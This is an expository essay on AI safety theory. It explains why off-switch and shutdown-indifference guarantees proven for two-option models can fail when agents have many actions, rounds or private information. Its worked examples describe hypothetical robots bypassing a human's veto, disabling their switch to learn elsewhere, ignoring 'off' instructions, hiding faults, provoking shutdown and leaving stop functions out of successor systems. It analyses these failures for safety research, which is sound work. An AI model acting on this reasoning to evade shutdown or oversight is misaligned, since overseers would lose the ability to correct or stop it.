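# Why safety properties proven for two-option choices often fail with many actions

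## What a two-option result is and what changes when options are added

In the theory of safe artificial agents, a two-option result is a theorem whose proof assumes that the agent, the person overseeing it or the comparison between its actions has only two alternatives that matter. Suppose a kitchen robot can only wash the dishes or be switched off by its owner. Safety then depends on whether washing is better than doing nothing, and an owner who knows the answer can use the switch accordingly. If the robot can also do a hundred other things, such as ironing or rewiring the kitchen, the owner can still approve or reject washing the dishes, but approval means only that washing is better than doing nothing. It doesn't show how washing compares with the other hundred actions, some of which may achieve the same result in a way the owner would never have approved.

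Researchers use small models deliberately. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) compare their model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game that represents many more complicated situations, and they expect their model's core insights to carry over. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study a shutdown button to understand what would make an agent corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected or shut down without trying to prevent or cause it. They don't expect anyone to build such a button into a real machine. So nobody in this literature thinks that real agents have only two options, but it is unclear which of the conclusions depend on that simplification.

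### Utility, policies and decision processes

Utility is a number that measures how strongly a chooser prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Carrying it therefore has the higher expected utility, 5, compared with 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes have utilities 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

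The menu is the set of options open to a chooser in one decision. Here it has two entries. Suppose we add a raincoat, with utility 4 in rain and 9 in the dry, for an expected utility of 6. The umbrella still beats leaving it at home, 5 to 4, because neither option has changed, but it is no longer the best choice. Much of what follows depends on whether a safety theorem only compares two options, a result that still holds when the menu grows, or identifies the best option, which a new entry can change.

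Most decisions that interest safety researchers come in sequence, and the usual model for a sequence is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an agent has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. The state records where the agent is and whether the vase is whole, and each action is a step in some direction. The agent gets its reward for arriving, and if the designers forgot to mention the vase, breaking it carries no penalty.

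A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, possibly with probabilities. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for rewards of 1, 2 and 3, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 4. Its policy is a yes-or-no choice for each room, which gives eight possible policies. If the robot may also clean a room with any probability in between, such as one half or one third, there are infinitely many policies, although each room still offers only two options, cleaning it or not.

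The number of policies grows quickly as actions are added. An agent with ten states and two actions in each has 1,024 deterministic policies, and a third action raises the number to 59,049. Listing every policy is infeasible in a rich action space, meaning a large or continuous set of actions in which the agent can usually reach the same effect in several ways.

### Where the "two" sits

Safety results rest on two options in at least four different ways, and it is easy to misfile them.

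In the off-switch game, the restriction is to one action on the world against none. A robot considers some action *a*, whose utility *U* to the human it does not know for certain. It can carry out *a* at once, bypassing oversight. It can defer, which means proposing *a* and waiting so that the human can stop it. Or it can switch itself off. The payoffs, which robot and human share, are these:

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human does not press |
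|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

This is a two-option model even though the robot has three moves, because every cell of the table is either *U*, meaning the action happens, or 0, meaning nothing does. The moves differ only in who decides between those two outcomes.

Limiting a switch to two positions is different from limiting an agent to two actions. In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, the agent takes an action from one finite set, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes an action from a second finite set. Both sets can be any finite size. Only the button is limited to two states, and the agent's utility function has a branch for each, which the designer must balance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds a similar split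 into the acts. Each act is a pair consisting of a shutdown variable, which is 0 or 1, and an element from a separate set of alternatives.

Impact measures penalise an agent for disturbing its surroundings, using a two-way comparison between its action and a baseline, which is usually what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues subtract from the task reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the actual state and the baseline. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the agent no longer gains by smashing the vase to save a second. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise assumes a "no-op" action, by which the agent does nothing, and measures how much any other action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of auxiliary goals, compared with the no-op. There can be any number of actions, but each is compared with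 the same baseline. As the review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes, formalising this baseline means assuming that a non-action exists. That assumption is unproblematic on a grid of squares, but it is less clear what the non-action would be for a car in the fast lane.

Finally, the restriction to two options can come from the decision rule itself. In some decisions, choosing an option is evidence about the chooser's circumstances, so how good the options look depends on which one the chooser takes. *Tournament Decision Theory* starts from a rule for such decisions. For each option, the chooser supposes they take it and works out how far it beats the other on that supposition. They then pick the option with the larger margin. The rule opens with the words "For all two-option cases" and gives no instruction for a third option, even though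 nothing about the situation limits the chooser to two.

### Reading a theorem for its scope

A theorem may not hold when the conditions it fixes change. The main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, covers every belief the robot might hold about *U*, including near-certainty that the action is good. But it assumes that the human chooses rationally, that the two share their payoffs, that there is one round, and that the robot considers only one action, *a*. The last assumption is easy to miss because it appears in the notation and not in the list of hypotheses.

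Unlike two-option results, the shutdown theorems of Soares and colleagues cover any finite set of actions, so adding an action does not by itself put an agent outside their scope. They assume a fixed division of everything the agent might observe into "pressed" and "not pressed". Any problem from adding actions would have to come from what those actions can do rather than from their number.

Some safety results depend on which set of policies they cover. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward (the measurable objective an agent gets in place of what its designers want) unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Whether a useful unhackable proxy exists depends on whether the set contains finitely many policies or all probabilistic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem for finite sets by requiring that the policies'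 visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one straight line. Two points always lie on a line, so the corrected theorem excludes sets of just two policies, where the original claim fails.

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* defines what it means to add an option to a single decision and change nothing else. A decision consists of the options, the possible states of the world, the chooser's desire for each option in each state, and the chooser's probabilities. A smaller decision is contained in a larger one if each old option keeps its desirability in every state and the probability of each state given each old option stays the same. Gallow calls this "The Simple View" and argues that some decisions need a further condition, but it is a good first test.

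The test matters because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option does not change how the existing options rank against each other. A diner who prefers steak to chicken but switches to chicken on hearing that there is also fish seems irrational. But suppose a guest at the boss's house chooses soda over beer to avoid looking like a drunkard, then chooses beer when whiskey is also offered, because beer now looks moderate. Gallow sees nothing irrational in this. The whiskey changed what choosing the other drinks would signal, and so changed how desirable they were. By the definition above, the guest faces a new decision rather than the old one with an option added.

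Something similar can happen between a robot and an owner who knows less than it does. The owner may interpret "shall I wash the dishes?" quite differently if the robot chose to ask this over a hundred alternatives than if washing is all it can do. Adding options then also changes the information in the proposal, so the number of options doesn't account for the whole effect.

Adding an action to a Markov decision process means specifying where it leads and what reward it brings, while leaving the existing actions' transitions and rewards unchanged. The values of the existing actions can still change, because an action's value includes the value of what the agent can do afterwards. For example, walking into the kitchen is worth more to a robot that can cook. A new action at a later step can therefore reorder the options at an earlier one, whereas adding the raincoat could only displace the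 umbrella from the top of the list.

### Changes that leave the menu alone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name several ways to complicate their game. One is to give the robot more options. The others are to add a penalty for disabling the switch, a human who is unsure what the robot plans, or a second human. Later work has mostly changed assumptions other than the number of options. Garber, Subramani and colleagues survey this work in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Carey dropped the assumption that human and robot share the same payoffs, Wängberg and colleagues changed the model of human error, and Freedman and Gleave considered repeated rounds and feedback that reduces the human's payoff. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also keeps the choice between doing nothing, acting and deferring. In its model, when the human is imperfectly rational, the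 robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

The contribution of Garber and colleagues themselves is a useful control, because they keep the single action and change only who knows what. In one of their examples a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type, and the human does not. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

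| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This averages 1 over the four combinations. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement, and in it the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. The guarantee fails here because the human no longer knows everything the assistant knows, even though no option was added.

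Extra rounds are harder to separate from extra actions, since each can be harmless without the other. Suppose a robot offers to do the dishes, and its owner declines and reaches for the off switch. The robot has some reason to stay on if it has another job to propose and a later round in which to propose it. If it lacks either, it doesn't have that reason. A sound example with both extra actions and extra rounds may therefore not show which of them caused the safety property to fail.

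A fair test of a two-option result keeps the information, the players, the number of rounds and the human's competence as the theorem assumes, and adds only options. Does a robot that is unsure what its owner wants still ask first when it could do two jobs instead of one? Does an agent designed to be indifferent to a button stay indifferent when some of its other actions affect whether anyone presses it? Can an agent have no preference about when it shuts down and still choose sensibly among many plans? How does the share of goals under which an agent would accept correction change as the number of possible outcomes grows? A penalty for departing from inaction might not restrain an agent that has six routes to the same effect, and a proxy that is safe across three policies might not be safe across all policies. The plainest version of the problem is in decision theory, where the question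 is whether a rule that handles two options well can be acceptably extended to three. For language models, the practical question is how much a test with two permitted answers can tell us about an agent that can run any command.

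## The off-switch game with one action and with several

A robot with only one possible action, *a*, can expect to do at least as well by deferring to a rational human as by acting at once or switching itself off. The robot has a belief about *U*, the utility of *a* to the human. If it acts at once, its expected payoff is E[*U*], the average of *U* under that belief. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers, a rational human who knows *U* lets the action go ahead when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative. The payoff is then the larger of *U* and 0, so the expected payoff is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be less than E[*U*] or 0.

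Suppose *a* is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 on average. Deferring avoids the loss and gives 1.8, a gain of 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this gain Δ, the robot's incentive to leave the switch to the human. Their Theorem 1 gives it as the smaller of two amounts: the average loss the human's veto prevents (0.8 here) and the average benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off (1.8 here). Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

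The assistant has less incentive to ask first when it is more confident that its action is good, but it still has some. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks her utility is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking has 40 and asking has 40.5. Rob still does better to ask, but he would just book if asking lowered the expected utility by more than half a unit.

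The theorem also needs the human's decision to depend on *U*. If lightning hit the switch 40% of the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would give 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6, and the robot would do better to act. With a random switch, waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off, so a designer could at best make the robot indifferent, as in the utility-indifference approach of Soares and colleagues.

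### Deferring is not quite learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. As Neth sets it out, a chooser has a finite menu of options *f* and can find out which of several signals *E* is true before choosing. Then

Σ *p*(*E*) × max E[*f* | *E*] ≥ max E[*f*],

where each maximum runs over the menu and the sum runs over the signals. The left side is the average result of hearing the signal and then picking the best option, and the right side is the result of picking now. Looking first can't hurt on average, because the chooser can always ignore the signal. Good assumes that the information is free, that the chooser maximises expected utility and is certain to update by conditionalisation (the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence), and that the menu is the same afterwards.

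Good's theorem applies to any number of options, but the off-switch result doesn't automatically extend to several actions, because deferring changes which options the robot has. Neth points out that a robot that defers can't hear "no" and go ahead anyway. With one action and a perfectly reliable human, this restriction makes no difference, since the robot wouldn't want to go ahead after a "no". It can make the robot worse off if the human's answer might be wrong, or if the robot could do something else instead.

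Neth considers what happens when Alice's reply is misleading with probability ε. Rob again thinks that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Asking and obeying is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 from booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, asking and obeying is worth 39.68. Hearing Alice's reply and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her reply. Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem and still won't defer. Neth concludes that designers have to worry about the robot's initial beliefs, although the attraction of the off-switch game was that they wouldn't have to specify exactly what the robot should want.

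### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered a human who makes mistakes, most of them when little is at stake. Their human lets the action go ahead with probability π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how noisy the human's decisions are. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin flip. For the action worth +3 or −2, deferring is worth about 1.62 if β is 1, well above the 1.0 from acting. If β is 5, deferring is worth only 0.84, so the robot bypasses the human.

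Theorem 2 gives the general condition when the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The other term is the benefit of a human whose decisions track *U*, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of a fault, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

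*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) simplifies this condition: the robot should defer if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). When σ and β both equal 1, it defers if the action's expected utility is from −0.5 to 0.5. Above that range it acts without asking, and below that range it switches itself off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the normal distribution and the particular form of human error aren't essential, by allowing any belief and any rate of error. If the human in the +3 or −2 example picks wrongly with probability *e* in both cases, deferring is worth 1.8(1 − *e*) − 0.8*e*, and the robot should defer if *e* is below about 31%.

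However, part of their method depends on the human having only two choices. They represent a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes maximises the opposite of the true utility. This works with two choices because any mistake means picking the worst one, but with a third choice, a mistake can also mean picking the middle one. If the options are worth 3, 0 and −2 and the human errs 10% of the time, the average loss is 0.3 if every mistake leads to the middle option and 0.5 if every mistake leads to the worst. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine the value of deferring, and the model must also specify which mistakes the human makes.

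Agrawal and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, under which the human picks each option with probability proportional to e^(*v*/β), where *v* is the option's utility.

### Several actions and one veto

Now give the robot *n* actions with utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, but keep everything else as in Theorem 1: one round, free feedback, and a rational human who knows all the utilities. The robot can carry out one action, propose one action, or do nothing. For any beliefs it might have,

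E[max(0, *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ)] ≥ maxᵢ E[max(0, *U*ᵢ)] ≥ max(0, maxᵢ E[*U*ᵢ]).

The right-hand term is the best the robot can do without asking. The middle term is the best it can do by proposing a single action that the human may veto, and the left-hand term is what the pair would get if the human chose from all the options. The right-hand inequality follows from applying Theorem 1 to each action in turn, so proposing an action is never worse than taking it, however many actions the robot has. The theorem doesn't cover the gap between the middle and left-hand terms, which is always zero when there is only one action.

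This gap exists because a veto protects the human only against outcomes worse than shutdown. Suppose there are three ways to clean an oven, worth 1, 6 and 10 to its owner, and shutdown is worth 0. If the robot proposes the one worth 1, a rational owner approves, because in a one-round game a veto leads to shutdown rather than a better proposal. A robot that shares the owner's goals will try to propose the best method, but may guess wrong. A robot with its own goals can propose whichever method it likes best among those the owner prefers to shutdown, and a larger menu gives it more to choose from. The veto protects even less when stopping is harmful. For example, a patient who would suffer badly if a surgical robot stopped halfway has to accept nearly any way of finishing.

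When the robot has several possible actions instead of one, a human veto can also change which action it proposes, sometimes to a more dangerous one. Suppose one action is certainly worth 1, while another is worth 3 or −10 with equal probability. Without a human to ask, the robot would take the safe action. If it can rely on a human to veto the risky action whenever it would be worth −10, and only then, proposing that action is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the robot proposes it instead. This is fine if the human never makes mistakes. If the human answers wrongly one time in ten, the risky proposal is worth only 0.85 and carries a 5% chance of losing 10.

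This problem doesn't arise if the actions don't compete. Suppose two jobs are each worth +1 or −1, the robot can do both, and their utilities add up. Separate vetoes on each are worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on average, and a human who chooses from the full menu of neither, either or both also gets 1. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the two arrangements are also equally good with a noisy human who follows the softmax rule, for any number of jobs. The problem therefore comes from the number of alternatives the robot has for the same slot, not the number of jobs it has to do.

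### When the robot can learn elsewhere

So far, a single veto has been worse than a free choice by the human but never worse than the robot acting alone. For a real failure, the robot needs an alternative that is better than deferring. Another source of information about the objective could provide one. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision about the switch is the only source, but they warn that a robot with another source may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. They don't work out a case with several actions, but one is easy to build from their warning.

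Suppose a robot can take one of two actions, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. If it proposes one of them, the human approves half the time, so the proposal has an expected value of 0.5. The robot could instead disable the switch, learn both values from some other source, and carry out a good action if there is one. At least one action is good three times out of four, so this has an expected value of 0.75. Disabling the switch is therefore better for the robot than deferring, even though the human is perfectly rational and feedback carries no penalty.

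The second action is essential to this. With one action, disabling the switch and learning its value elsewhere gives 0.5, exactly what the robot gets by deferring, and only if the other source is perfect. As the number of actions grows, the other source can be less and less accurate:

| Competing actions | Propose one action | Learn all values elsewhere, then choose | Human chooses from full menu | Accuracy at which another source matches deferring |
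|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 75% |

The accuracy in the last column is the probability that the source is right about each action. With ten actions, the robot does better if it bypasses a human who is never wrong and consults a source that is wrong nearly a quarter of the time, because only the source can help it choose between actions.

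The example depends on the order of events. If the robot can consult the other source and then ask the human, it learns which action is good, proposes that one and gets 0.75 without disabling its switch. It has an incentive to disable the switch only if deferring means giving up the outside information, for instance because its owner will switch it off before it has finished looking. Adding actions gives the robot something worth learning, but doesn't by itself put learning in conflict with oversight.

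The problem disappears if the human can choose from the full menu. With two actions, a yes-or-no question allowed only two replies for three possible outcomes (one action, the other, or neither), whereas the full menu allows one reply for each outcome. However much the robot learns, it cannot average more than E[max(0, *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ)], and a rational human who picks the best option achieves that. Theorem 1 therefore holds in full for any number of actions, and the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch to learn more.

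With this repair, though, the human has to know what every option is worth, and a noisy human may do worse with a long menu than with a short one. Suppose one action is worth 2 and eight others are worth nothing, and the human follows the softmax rule of Agrawal and colleagues with β = 1. If the robot proposes the useful action and the human can only approve or refuse it, the result is worth 1.76 on average. If the human has to pick from all nine actions and shutdown, the average is 0.90. Real people may be better at ignoring useless options than this rule implies, but the full menu clearly isn't the safe choice for every human. A shortlist from the robot would be easier to handle, but it would bring back the risk that the best action isn't on it.

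### More candidates and less asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a different drawback of having many actions from the designer's side. In their simulations, a designer builds a robot for customers whose preferences vary, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what they want. The designer can program the robot to treat this indication as noisier than it is. The robot is then less certain about what the customer wants and has more incentive to defer, but it also makes worse use of its information and produces less value. It produces the most value when the noise it assumes matches the actual noise.

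Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then varied the number of actions that the robot could propose or carry out. The more actions it had, the more value the designer had to give up to secure the same minimum incentive to defer. This loss comes from exaggerating the robot's uncertainty, not from having the robot ask. A robot that underrates its information has more chances to propose the wrong action when it has more to choose from. They infer that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as a machine's decisions become more complex, though their evidence is simulations with normal distributions, not a theorem.

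Even a robot with accurate beliefs may ask a noisy human less often as its number of possible actions grows. This follows from the threshold of Agrawal and colleagues. When σ = β = 1, the robot bypasses the human whenever it expects an action to be worth more than 0.5. If the expected utilities of its candidate actions are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the robot bypasses the human about 16% of the time with one candidate, 29% with two and 82% with ten.

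With more actions to choose from, the robot has more chances to find one that looks good enough to take without asking, even if the human and the robot's uncertainty about each action stay the same. The best-looking of many candidates also tends to look better than it is, which makes the problem worse. The guarantee for a perfectly rational human still holds, because it doesn't depend on how high the expected utility is. But a small amount of human error that would be harmless with one action can matter a great deal when the robot picks the best of many.

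### A hundred rounds

More rounds give the robot another reason to disregard the switch, a point for which Freedman and Gleave are the usual reference. In a game of 100 rounds, for example, the robot can perform action *a*, worth −1 each time, or action *b*, worth +1 each time, but it doesn't know these values. It can also do nothing for a round and stay on. When the human tells it to shut down, it has to carry out the shutdown itself.

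In the first round the robot proposes *a*, and the human replies "off". The robot correctly infers that *a* isn't worth doing. If this were the only round, it might as well shut down. But there are 99 rounds left, and *b* might be good. If the robot thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, its expected payoff from staying on and proposing *b* in the next round is 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, compared with 0 from shutting down. So it interprets "off" as "not *a*" and ignores the instruction to shut down.

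Like the robot that offered to do the dishes, this one has a reason to stay on only if it has both another action and a later round, so the game isn't evidence that extra actions alone defeat the off-switch theorem. The robot loses something by being shut down because there are later rounds, and the second action gives it something useful to do in them. Its behaviour is also milder than outright resistance, since it never carries out the action that the human rejected.

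The robot's reading of "off" is reasonable too, because a human who wants *b* but is offered *a* has no other way to refuse. As in the one-round example, the human needs more replies. We can add a third, "wait", which means that the robot shouldn't do *a* but may stay on and suggest something else. If a rational human says "off" when "wait" is available, the robot can infer that *b* isn't worth doing either, and it no longer has a reason to stay on.

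The repair works only if the human never says "off" by mistake. Suppose a human who should say "wait" says "off" 1% of the time, but otherwise answers correctly. After hearing "off", the robot still gives *b* about a 1% chance of being good. Proposing *b* has no downside and could gain 99, so the robot can expect to gain about 0.98 by ignoring the instruction. Any error rate above zero gives it some reason to check again. Having more actions makes the problem worse, because a human who says "off" is then saying that none of the remaining actions is worth trying, and could be wrong about any of them.

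The game becomes a single round again if the robot proposes a whole plan, including what it will do after each of the human's later replies. In this conditional off-switch game, Theorem 1 applies to each plan as it did to each action, so if the human can evaluate the plan perfectly, proposing it is never worse than carrying it out. But a robot that can do *a*, *b* or nothing in each of 100 rounds has 3¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, even counting only plans that don't depend on the human's replies. Nobody could compare them all, and people are likely to make more mistakes about a long plan than about one step.

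The human could go back to judging single actions by refusing every plan that doesn't ask permission before each one, but the robot would then ask before it picks up a mug and again before it rinses a plate. If each question reduces utility by some amount, the robot should ask only when Δ is larger than that amount. It would ask about the action worth +3 or −2 as long as the reduction was less than 0.8, while a reduction of 0.6 would be enough to stop Rob from asking about the hotel he was fairly sure of. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows that in the extreme case, where messages reduce utility and the robot is certain what the human wants, it never defers, even to a rational human. Other many-round models still limit the robot to acting or asking, but give the human more possible replies. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), for example, the overseer can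 substitute another action for the one proposed.

### Failures with the menu held fixed

Several well-known failures of the off-switch theorem need no extra actions. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the assistant sometimes does best by running its code without asking, because it and the human each know something the other doesn't. They also give a variant in which the assistant asks less often when the human knows more.

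In this variant, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two types. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to ask about both types of code, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which gives an average payoff of 4/3. The better-informed human allows the two to divide the work in a way that gives a higher payoff, and in this case the assistant asks less.

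Garber and colleagues also prove that always asking the human is among the best arrangements if the assistant knows nothing useful that the human doesn't also know. The original game satisfies this condition because its human knows everything relevant. The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of actions grows, since an assistant that has searched through thousands of actions will usually know things about them that the human doesn't.

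Adding agents can also break the guarantee. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control one advertising campaign, under a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent is mildly optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. If the other agent is off, waiting for approval is worth 0.49 and launching at once is worth 0.48, so each agent would wait on its own. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint result is a weighted average of the two. If one agent launches while the other waits, the manager might run only the first agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to go badly. For an agent whose counterpart launches, waiting is therefore worth −0.18 and launching −0.10. The only stable outcome is that both agents launch without asking. Both would still have waited if the values of the two campaigns had added up instead of being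 averaged.

Incomparable values weaken the guarantee less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* covers a human with several utilities, such as cost and comfort, and no fixed way to trade them off. With a rational human and an uncertain robot, the guarantee weakens from "deferring is always optimal" to "deferring is never dominated", meaning that no other choice is clearly better. The robot may be unable to rank deferring against acting, but it has no reason to avoid the human. The paper treats the two results as practically the same, and calling this a failure would be an exaggeration.

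Neth objects to the theorem's assumptions about the robot. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to receive information, because the information might mislead it. An agent whose beliefs aren't precise probabilities may also prefer not to receive it. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser will turn down free information in some situations if it isn't certain that it will update correctly, and no real machine can be certain of this because exact updating is too hard to compute in general. The result is only that such situations exist, and Neth grants that a robot might still defer most of the time. But he argues that this isn't enough for a provable guarantee, particularly when a single unapproved action could be irreversible.

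## Making an agent indifferent to a two-position switch

In the off-switch game, a robot leaves its switch alone because it is unsure what the human wants. Utility indifference is meant to work even for an agent that is certain of its goal. The designer compensates the agent for shutdown, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives are uncertain and a guard with a finger on a detonator. The AI has a strong reason to take control of the detonator or the guard unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

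Soares and colleagues apply this idea to their shutdown model, in which the programmers can press a button between the agent's first action and its second. The programmers have written two utility functions: *U*N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and *U*S, which rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine these into one function *U* that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when they press the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. The agent should otherwise maximise *U*N.

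*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third requirement because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Balancing the two positions

The simplest combination uses *U*N if nobody presses the button and gives shutdown a fixed utility *c* if somebody does. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse can just work, work while hiding its faults from the programmers, or work while making a mess to provoke them. Hiding and provoking each reduce *U*N by 1, and they change the chance that the programmers press the button:

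| First action | *U*N if not pressed | Chance of pressing | Value if *c* = 0 | Value if *c* = 10 | Value if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just work | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hide faults | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent hides its faults if shutdown is worth too little and provokes the programmers if it is worth too much. To prevent both, *c* must be between 7.75 and 10.25. If hiding and provoking reduced *U*N by only 0.1, *c* would have to be between 9.775 and 10.025.

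A constant that works for one set of options can also be wrong for a larger set. Suppose the agent finds a better job, worth 15, again with an even chance of shutdown. If *c* is still 10, doing this job openly is worth 12.5. Doing it while hiding faults lowers *U*N to 14 but is worth 13.6, so the agent now hides its faults.

Soares and colleagues therefore replace the constant with a correction term that depends on the first action *a*₁. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets *U*S plus

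*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*N | not pressed; *a*₁] − E[*U*S | pressed; *a*₁].

The first part of the correction gives the agent the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the value it expects from *U*S. If safe shutdown is worth 0 under *U*S, the correction is 10 for just working, 9 for hiding or provoking, 15 for the better job and 14 for the better job with hidden faults. Each action now has the same expected value whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of shutdown, and it does the better job openly.

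This holds for any finite number of first actions. The agent always prefers the one with the highest E[*U*N | not pressed; *a*₁], and won't give up any of that expected utility to make shutdown more or less likely. It also shuts down when told to, because by then the first action has fixed the correction and only *U*S can affect its choice. Before then, it acts exactly like a *U*N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, which causes problems when certain kinds of first action are available.

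### Successors, coins and bets

Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and can include a function that stops the machinery when somebody presses the button. Leaving it out saves a little time, worth 0.01 under *U*N, but *U*S is −1,000 if the machinery keeps running after a press. With the function, the agent expects 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. Without it, the agent expects 10.01 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the correction rises to 10.01 + 1,000, which cancels the −1,000 and makes the total 10.01 again. The agent therefore leaves the function out.

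Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how bad the result under *U*S. The agent also won't try to keep its own switch working. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* attributes the failure to the subtraction of *U*S and offers the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The failure requires only two possible first actions, building with the stop function or without it.

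*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which indifference does ensure shutdown. The main assumption is that any first action that is best if no shutdown comes also leaves the human informed and able to shut down the agent and its subagents. The heavy machinery violates this assumption. Although the indifference theorem covers every first action, a designer would have to check this assumption again for each new one.

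The second failure also takes only two first actions. A coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch, which is worth 5 on average, or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[*U*N | not pressed] is 10. So the agent builds the arm, even though this can't prevent tails. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that the programmers press the button.

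Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. The agent would evaluate the outcome if an intervention kept the button unpressed, without treating the unpressed button as evidence about the coin. The arm would then be worth 5, the same as watching. Arbital describes a proposal of this kind by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. It also describes a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and other events.

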